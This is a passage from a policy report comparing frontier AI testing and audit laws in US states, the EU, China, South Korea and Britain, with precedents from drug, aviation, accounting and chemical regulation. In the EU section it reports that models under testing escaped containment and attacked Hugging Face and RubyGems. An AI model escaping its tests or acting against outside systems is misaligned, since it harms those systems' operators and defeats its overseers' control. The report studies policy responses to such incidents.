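The content of the audits also made them easier to accept. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer is keeping to its own published framework, and does not have to test the model. The framework supplies the standard, which partly answers TechNet's objection, but a developer with a vague framework will have an easy audit. The penalties are light too. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of that revenue. The first audits are not due until 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

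California took a different approach to audits in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets out how "independent verification organizations" can assess AI systems, according to CIO Dive. Developers do not have to hire any of these auditors or organizations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813's framework voluntary.

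Even so, technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The bill had passed the state Senate 31 to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The June version that the committee analysed gave the work to a new seven-member commission, whereas the Government Operations Agency runs the framework under the version Newsom signed. Under the June version, nobody would have been liable merely for failing to meet one of the new standards. The opponents probably had later legislation in mind, because a state with registered auditors and written standards needs only a short bill to make audits compulsory.

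### Federal pressure and the bill that died in Utah

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tells federal agencies to resist state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The order can't override those laws by itself. As the law firm Baker Botts explains, the Commerce Department must first identify a state law and refer it to the Justice Department, which must then sue and convince a judge that the law is invalid. On January 9 the Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force to bring such suits, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

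The order also outlines limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration's AI Action Plan had recommended the same in July 2025, along with a Federal Communications Commission review of whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work. A threat to withhold funding has little force until it specifies the programme and the state law, and these threats did not stop the states that were furthest along. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois acted seven months later.

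In court, the administration has so far supported challenges to other kinds of state AI law. xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order had named. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but the law remained central to the federal campaign (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August, the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

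The closest case to the frontier laws is xAI's December 2025 challenge to a California law on disclosing training data. A judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The refusal is somewhat encouraging for supporters of the frontier laws, which also rely mainly on disclosure, but it was only a preliminary ruling.

White House officials had more success opposing a Utah bill with a memo. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It required no audits, but it went further on protecting children. A large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users would have had to publish a child-protection plan if minors were likely to use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). After a House committee approved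 the bill unanimously, the White House sent a one-sentence memo to the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, on February 12. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal argument. Officials also spoke to Fiefia several times but suggested no changes that would satisfy them, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

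The House then set the bill aside on a motion by its Republican majority leader and never held a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Utah's leaders gave their own reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", and Cullimore objected that it regulated a technology in general, whereas Utah's earlier laws dealt with particular uses, as Deseret News (2026) reports. These objections may have been sincere, since the leaders supported another of Fiefia's bills, on chatbots and minors. But the unanimous committee vote suggests that HB 286 had strong support until the White House intervened. A January poll also found that more than 90 per cent of Utah voters favoured each part of the bill.

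A White House memo influences state leaders who belong to the president's party and want his goodwill. Pritzker and Newsom lose nothing by defying Trump and may gain votes in a Democratic primary. Defying Trump did not stop Fiefia from winning his Republican primary in June, when he beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

The White House's complaint about a patchwork fits state AI legislation as a whole, since legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions, but it fits the frontier laws poorly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's and New York's. A developer that complies with one of them already meets most of the requirements of the others. These laws would become more of a patchwork if each state added its own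 kind of audit. The Illinois law also prevents a patchwork within the state by barring towns and counties from regulating AI.

State officials of both parties have resisted preemption. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the House discussion draft. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to mandate safety testing and leave state laws alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

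The Justice Department has since merged its AI task force into a larger one that mainly pursues foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open cases, and it also coordinates the civil suits the department brings, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It can still sue states, but it now has many other responsibilities.

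### Do states pass disclosure first and audits later?

So far, states seem to begin with disclosure requirements and add audits later, without giving officials the power to approve or block a release. Disclosure is likely to come before audits because auditors need something to check, and disclosure laws make developers write it. Disclosure laws also require little of the leading companies, since most of them published safety frameworks before any state required it.

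The state laws only loosely fit a pattern of disclosure first and audits later. Illinois passed both in the same law, so the pattern appears only when the California, New York and Illinois laws are compared by date. If only one of three laws contains audits, that law has a one-in-three chance of coming last anyway. California is a better example because it passed disclosure requirements in 2025 and an audit framework in 2026, but it is only one state and the audits are voluntary.

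The three laws are also not independent of one another. CSIS notes that state legislators coordinated their bills and that largely the same companies and advocacy groups took part in each state. Illinois and New York adapted California's text, which the industry had already come to tolerate. The laws are therefore more accurately counted as one political settlement that two other states copied than as three separate successes.

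Timing could also explain why the Illinois audit bill passed in May 2026. By that spring Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, and the largest developers were more willing to accept outside checks. The bill might have passed even if no state had enacted a disclosure law first. Comparing states cannot separate the two explanations, because by 2026 every legislature had California's disclosure law to copy.

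There is even less evidence about approval power. None of the bills in the table would have made a developer wait for an official's permission before releasing a model, so the states haven't rejected that idea. SB 1047 came closest to a power to stop a model because it included a shutdown duty, but one governor's veto ended it. CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Their sponsors evidently decided that it wasn't worth the fight, given what they expected to pass in 2025 and early 2026.

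Illinois required audits almost unanimously over the objections of the trade associations, so such opposition does not always block a mandate. Leaving audits out does not guarantee passage either, since Utah's HB 286 did so and still failed. But six attempts, some of them copies of others, are not enough to estimate the percentage chance that the next state will adopt audits. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference decided the outcome. Utah had the only Republican legislature and was the only state to receive a White House memo, so the effects of these two factors on HB 286 cannot be separated.

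### What the 2026 elections change

In January Democrats will control the governorship and both legislative chambers in 22 states with more than half of the US population, according to The Week's *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027*. Lubin's *One big midterm result was overlooked by many* lists the new ones as Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In these states a Republican chamber or governor will no longer be able to stop a frontier AI bill, and a memo from Trump's White House is unlikely to stop one.

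A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would require third-party audits, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. It would cover some models that cost only $5 million to train, if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS thinks legislators could still drop the audit requirement, as they did in California. Amy Klobuchar will be Minnesota's next governor, which makes a law there more likely but removes one of the main Democratic negotiators on AI safety from the Senate.

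The new majorities have other priorities, though. Democratic leaders in these states talk mostly about the cost of living, health care and abortion, and when they mention technology, they usually mean data centres and electricity bills. Frontier AI safety bills will have to compete for time in legislatures, many of which meet for only a few months a year. Copying the Illinois law would save a busy legislature most of the drafting. In Georgia, North Carolina and Texas, where the parties now share control of the legislature, a bill would need support from both parties, which the Illinois bill had.

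California could go much further than any state has. On November 18 Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations that the state set safety standards and require independent tests during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, officials could order it to shut the model down. Developers would have to show that they could do this, which revives an idea that helped defeat SB 1047 two years earlier. The panel also recommends licensing auditors and suggests that the state might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

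The shutdown order would apply in an emergency, so it would still not give officials the power to approve releases. The mandatory tests could come close to giving them that power, depending on what the final bill lets them do about a model that fails. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed a bill on mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker one to slow the pace of AI development. Newsom planned an executive order for the second week of December so that agencies could prepare for such laws before the legislature passed them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He would prefer a special session, because its laws could take effect at once, but his term is almost over.

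The decision will probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent would commit to Newsom's requirements, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra promised to write independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. But to balance the budget, he also needs the AI boom to continue. Income-tax receipts have run well above forecasts because people got rich from AI shares, and Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, reports a warning from the legislature's budget analyst that a crash would cause severe shortfalls. This risk should not deter Becerra much from mandatory tests, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for them. He may find it harder to keep his promise of shutdown authority, which could be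 used against a company's best-selling product.

Congress could still override state audit requirements before anyone has tried them out. Illinois does not require developers to undergo an audit until January 1, 2028, almost a year after the new Congress takes office.

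## Where evaluations are already required: the European Union, China and other countries

Developers that sell their most capable models in the European Union have had to evaluate them by law since August 2025, more than two years before the first Illinois audit is due. China has required a security assessment of public chatbots since 2023, and South Korea's law on advanced models took effect in January 2026. Britain has one of the strongest government testing institutes in the world but no law that requires developers to use it.

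### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly what American bills call frontier models. According to activemind.legal's *Article 55*, a developer must evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

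The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models exceed 10^26 operations and about 15 fall between the two thresholds, so the European threshold would cover about six times as many models as the American one. A developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these rules, can also add a model that falls below the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

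The Act lets developers evaluate their own models. The requirement for external evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. According to CSIS, a company that signs the Code must use external evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or it cannot find adequate experts. The first exception covers minor updates, and the second could exempt many releases while qualified evaluators are scarce. Companies objected that even this requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

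European law requires evaluation but not approval. Under the Code, a developer finishes its risk assessment before release and sends the AI Office a report on the model at about the time it goes on sale, but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The Commission can act against a model later. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty in the Illinois law. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office starts by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in Europe.

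The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials conducting these evaluations to ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Officials may also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they tested.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the AI Act. The emergency order in the American FRONTIER Act is similar but would depend only on the danger. The difference may be small in practice, because a developer that releases a dangerous model without reducing the risk has probably also broken Article 55 of the AI Act.

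### How the European Union adopted the duty

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and set no duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models" and began negotiating with the Council, which represents the member states.

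France, Germany and Italy came close to stopping the new duties. In November 2023 they circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, argued publicly that the rules could kill the company. CSIS finds that member states' negotiators had been reluctant from the start to impose obligations on frontier developers.

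The three governments were in a strong bargaining position because they needed only one more country, however small, to block a law in the Council. Blocking a law requires at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together have about 47 per cent.

Negotiators reached a compromise on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament secured binding duties and fines, while the three governments secured a high threshold that exempted most European developers and broadly worded duties, to be detailed later in a code that the industry would help write. France kept raising doubts into the new year, but the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text unanimously in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

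The duty probably survived because it was part of a larger bill. By late 2023 the AI Act also contained bans on some kinds of surveillance and detailed rules for AI in hiring, policing and medicine. A government that blocked the Act over foundation models would have lost all of these provisions, with a European election only six months away. France, Germany and Italy might well have defeated a separate bill on frontier models. An American testing requirement attached to the defence bill would have similar protection.

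Europe also had few frontier developers of its own, so most of the cost would fall on American companies, whose employees and investors do not vote in European elections. The resistance came mainly from the two countries with the most promising developers, which fits this explanation. In the United States, by contrast, nearly all the developers that a testing law would burden are American.

The Code came out in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

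The duty has also survived a campaign to loosen the Act. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and, for some products, to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But the powers over frontier models took effect on time. Models on sale before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027.

### The first months of enforcement

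The AI Office used its new powers within four weeks. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

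In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Euronews called these cases the first test of the Act's limits, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

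Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It regulates products that companies place on the market and exempts research, and the models that attacked Hugging Face and other organisations were undergoing tests. The Commission has given two answers. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said more narrowly that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. A company that is fined will surely ask a court to decide. American drafters can avoid the problem by explicitly covering training and internal use, as Amodei's November principles do.

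Enforcement also depends on companies reporting incidents. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, signatories complained more broadly that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

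The AI Office will need staff for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor developers, and it can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. It would still struggle to examine every covered model in depth, but it doesn't have to, because developers can release models before it finishes. A staff shortage therefore only makes its oversight patchier.

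By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It was still gathering information, so it had not yet faced the hardest political test, imposing a large fine or a market restriction on an American company.

### China's assessment before public release

China comes closer than Europe to requiring approval before release. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI cover services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which in practice means most public chatbots. Providers of these services must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

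The provider does much of the testing itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there can test the model with their own questions before sending the file to Beijing. The rules call this step a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't safely launch a service to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing.

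A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the tests cover, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.

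These tests are far easier to run than an uplift study or a simulated attack on a network, but they measure something different, so a model could pass them all and still help an expert attacker. The rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, and some of the most serious frontier risks could come from those models. China's system is therefore good evidence that a government can make companies wait for a review, but poor evidence about reviews of dangerous capabilities.

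Even so, the regulator accepted 238 services in 2024, an impressive rate of about 20 a month, though reviewing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities would take much longer.

Chinese officials could adopt the rule quickly because almost no one was in a position to block it. Seven government agencies issued it without a vote in the legislature. No opposition party could campaign against it, and developers had no realistic hope that a court would strike it down. The Communist Party also wanted the rule to protect itself, since a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects threatens its control of information. An American president who wanted to test models in order to control information would face a First Amendment challenge.

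There was still some bargaining, since even a one-party state has reason to listen to an AI industry it wants to develop. A draft from April 2023 required providers to guarantee that training data and answers were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could do. After companies and scholars objected, the final version in July required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted services that are not open to the public.

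### South Korea's light duty and Britain's missing bill

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government later set the threshold at 10^26 operations, probably more than any Korean company had used at the time, and promised at least a year without fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Act also supports the AI industry, so members could vote for it as an economic bill. Its easy passage is weak evidence of how a legislature would treat a duty that was expensive for developers.

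Britain seems much more likely than the United States to mandate evaluations. It set up its testing institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and it then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. A government with a majority that large controls the legislative timetable and can pass almost any bill it cares about.

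The British government mentioned legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans, but named no bill. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year and would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In 2025 ministers put it off, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration. They also talked of a broader bill that would cover copyright, the subject of a bitter dispute between technology companies and artists. More than two years after the 2024 election, Britain still has no such law.

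The British bill was highly feasible by Lawford-Smith's definition, which leaves out ministers' own reluctance. A forecaster who looked only at the number of votes and veto points would have wrongly expected it to pass. The institute may have added to ministers' reluctance, because developers already let it test their models and ministers could get much of the information they wanted without a quarrel with American companies or the US government.

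Britain also counts against the simple theory that countries with few domestic developers can easily adopt mandatory evaluations. It has Google DeepMind, but most of the other companies that a British law would bind are American. Unlike Britain, the European Union was already considering a large bill when the issue arose.

### Do foreign rules make an American law easier to pass?

Supporters can argue that the leading American companies already bear much of the cost of a testing mandate. Five of them signed the European Code, and all must comply with Article 55 if they sell in Europe. For example, a developer might spend $20 million a year on evaluations for the AI Office and face an American law requiring tests that cost the same. If American regulators accepted three-quarters of the European work, the new law would add only $5 million a year.

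The saving disappears if American officials insist on their own tests. A classified benchmark from the National Security Agency would have no European equivalent, and the government is unlikely to share it. Europe also doesn't impose a waiting period, so an American one would add a new cost. Foreign compliance therefore lowers the cost of required testing, but it hardly affects the cost of government approval power, which worries developers more.

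The companies' positions are loosely consistent with this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and want a federal mandate, while Meta did not sign and has campaigned against state rules. But a company's general attitude to regulation could explain both its decision on the Code and its position on American rules. The British case is stronger evidence, and it weighs against the argument. Google DeepMind and the American labs face the European duty whether or not Britain legislates, so a British law should have added little to their obligations, yet the bill still stalled.

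European practice might also answer the American objection that auditors have no accepted standards. Companies and the AI Office are working out what "state of the art" means under Article 55, and Congress could adopt the definition they reach.

It is less clear that Europe is exporting its rules. CSIS doubts that a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU standards, explains why European and American rules look alike. Biden's 2023 order came before the European compromise, and its compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Many of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic, including Bengio, who supported California's SB 1047 before he helped write the Code. If American ideas shaped the European rules, a US senator can support similar rules without copying Europe.

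American opponents of mandatory evaluations will describe them as European imports. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on competition in digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act would probably get the same reaction. Republicans who are open to testing would then have to explain why they wanted to do to American companies what the EU had just done.

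A fine could also lead American developers to lobby harder for a federal law, if they thought Europe would accept evaluations done under that law in place of its own. That would require an agreement between governments, which is hard to imagine while Trump treats European digital rules as theft.

Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement on AI and that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opening with the new Congress after the midterms. Public encouragement from the EU may please Democrats who already support testing, but it is unlikely to attract the four or more Republican senators that a bill needs, and could easily put them off.

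### The argument about competition with China

Chinese companies have to wait for their government before they launch a chatbot at home. This only partly answers the most common foreign-policy objection to mandatory testing, which is that American companies would wait for permission while Chinese ones raced ahead. Chinese reviews concentrate on political content, and they don't stop a laboratory from training a more capable model or using it internally.

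How much of their lead American developers would lose to a review depends on which stage it delays. Suppose they are six months ahead and a law delays each public release by 30 days. Their lead in released products falls to five months and stays there, because they can work on the next model during the review. If the law instead makes them wait 90 days before using each new model to develop its successor, the delays can add up. With two generations a year, developers could lose up to six months, their whole lead, in the first year. The objection is therefore weak against a short review before release and much stronger against Amodei's proposed waiting period, unless China agrees to something similar.

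Rules on market access can reduce the disadvantage. The European duty applies to any developer that offers a covered model in the EU, and the AI Office has sent binding requests to both Chinese and American firms. An American law could cover every model offered in the United States. But it would not slow Chinese developers in China or in countries without such a rule, and it could do little about model weights that anyone can download.

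Opponents can also cite China's system as a warning. Carvao, who supports narrow and quick reviews, cautions that a safety review without clear limits can gradually turn into licensing, and points out that Chinese reviews mix safety with political control. Conservatives may find this objection more persuasive than the one about speed. It applies to an open-ended review by officials who answer to the president, but a bill can address much of it by naming the dangers, setting a deadline and letting developers appeal to a court.

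## What precedents in other industries and in the courts show

Supporters of mandatory AI testing often compare it with drug approval or the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. These comparisons help a bill's sponsors because legislators are familiar with medicines and air travel, but few have seen a model evaluation. A precedent also gives sponsors wording to copy, an agency that already does similar work, and some idea of the cost. However, opponents can usually find delays, disasters it failed to prevent, and friendly relations with industry in the same agency's record.

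### Drug approval in 1938 and 1962

The United States took 24 years to move from requiring safety tests for new drugs to requiring the government's explicit approval. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Congress to replace a 1906 law that let companies sell untested drugs. The bill stalled for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, even though the agency exhibited harmful or useless products that were all legal. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new drug for infections in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models. The medicine killed 107 people by the FDA's count, many of them children, and President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938.

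Under that law's release-by-default clause, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety, but approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected, as Time's *Medicine* (1962) explains. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, still kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. She found the evidence thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. A determined reviewer could therefore nearly veto a drug, but a more compliant one might have let thalidomide through.

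The 1962 law began as an attack on high prices. Senator Estes Kefauver held 17 months of hearings, then introduced a bill, S. 1552, that would have made companies license new drugs to competitors after three years for a fee of 8 per cent. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes how manufacturers presented the bill as a communist attack on free enterprise and bought advertisements in popular magazines. The American Medical Association, which depended on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Wilkening writes that Kefauver lost the Kennedy administration's support by refusing to drop any provision. But Kennedy endorsed the bill that April in his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962), so the break can't have been complete.

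That summer, Americans learned that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Both chambers then passed a revised bill unanimously, and the House approved the final text by 347 to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. It left out Kefauver's proposed patent changes and most of his price measures. An oral history at the National Library of Medicine suggests that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law. But because of Kefauver's work, Congress already had a bill to revise when the scandal broke.

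The drug industry's objections in 1962 resemble those in the AI debate. At House hearings that June, witnesses warned that delay would cause deaths, that inspectors could expose trade secrets, and that regulation would "throttle small industry" while helping large firms. The Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes* collects these statements. The last warning had some basis, since *Time* magazine expected the law to hurt weaker companies and make little difference to the leading ones, whose standards were already high.

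Opponents of an FDA for AI can also cite evidence from after the 1962 drug law. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, although some of the decline began before the law. *Orphans in the Market* links the cost of the new trials to the neglect of drugs for rare diseases, which Congress began to subsidise in 1983. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law a product of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most, so the tests Congress demanded after the disaster could have missed it. Tests on rabbits would have caught it. Supporters can answer that a review of drugs on sale before 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984.

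### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers and airlines asked for federal regulation because they thought the public would not fly in large numbers until the government vouched for aircraft and pilots. Congress gave the Commerce Department that job in the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. AI companies have a similar but weaker interest in public trust, because people who are afraid to fly can stay home, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that carried it out.

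To certify a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer proposes a design, agrees with the FAA on a set of tests, and then tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. It may sell the aircraft once the agency is satisfied that it has met every requirement. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. Since 1950 Congress has let it delegate some of the work to private individuals, and under a 2005 rule large manufacturers choose employees to act on the agency's behalf.

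Boeing and other manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more certification work to them, and an FAA funding law of October 5, 2018 granted this. Twenty-four days later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made this software more powerful late in development without making the change clear to all the FAA officials concerned, and had persuaded the agency to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had also reviewed the plane as a modification of a 1967 design, which limited how much of it had to meet current standards.

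Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 by attaching a reform to a large spending bill. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for pressuring them.

The 737 MAX is a warning for any AI law that relies on developers to test their own models or treats an updated model as a minor change. *Certified Safe* nevertheless takes FAA certification as its main template, citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. It is also out of date, because a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though that accident was unrelated to the certification of new designs.

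### Company audits after Enron

Federal law has required public companies to hire independent auditors since the 1930s, but for almost 70 years the accounting profession largely supervised itself. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other services for the company. That year the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to bar auditors from much of the consulting they did for companies they audited. The big accounting firms enlisted members of Congress against him, and he settled for a weaker rule.

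Enron collapsed in December 2001. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and the accounting profession fought a stricter one by Senator Paul Sarbanes. His committee approved it on June 18, a week before the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. Little resistance remained after that, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. The Act banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for companies they audit and created a board, funded mainly by fees on public companies, to inspect auditors.

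The Enron and WorldCom scandals show that a law can pass quickly without deaths if enough voters lose savings or jobs. An AI-assisted attack on banks might have a similar effect.

The September 2026 accord and the Illinois law resemble financial auditing before Enron's collapse, because developers hire the auditors and no public board inspects the auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers would be closer to the one adopted after Enron.

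Sarbanes-Oxley also gives reason to distrust cost estimates. The SEC expected the Act's rules on internal controls to cost each company about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's extra fees. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, large companies reported an average first-year cost of more than $4 million, including those fees. Smaller companies complained so persistently that in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside check on their controls.

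### Chemical testing and the bargain of 2016

Congress spent about five years on the Toxic Substances Control Act before President Ford signed it in October 1976. The chemical industry fought mandatory testing of every new substance and largely won. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it first. If the agency did nothing, the company could go ahead. The Act also let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market.

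Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, which was difficult without the tests. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" remedy, as the Act required.

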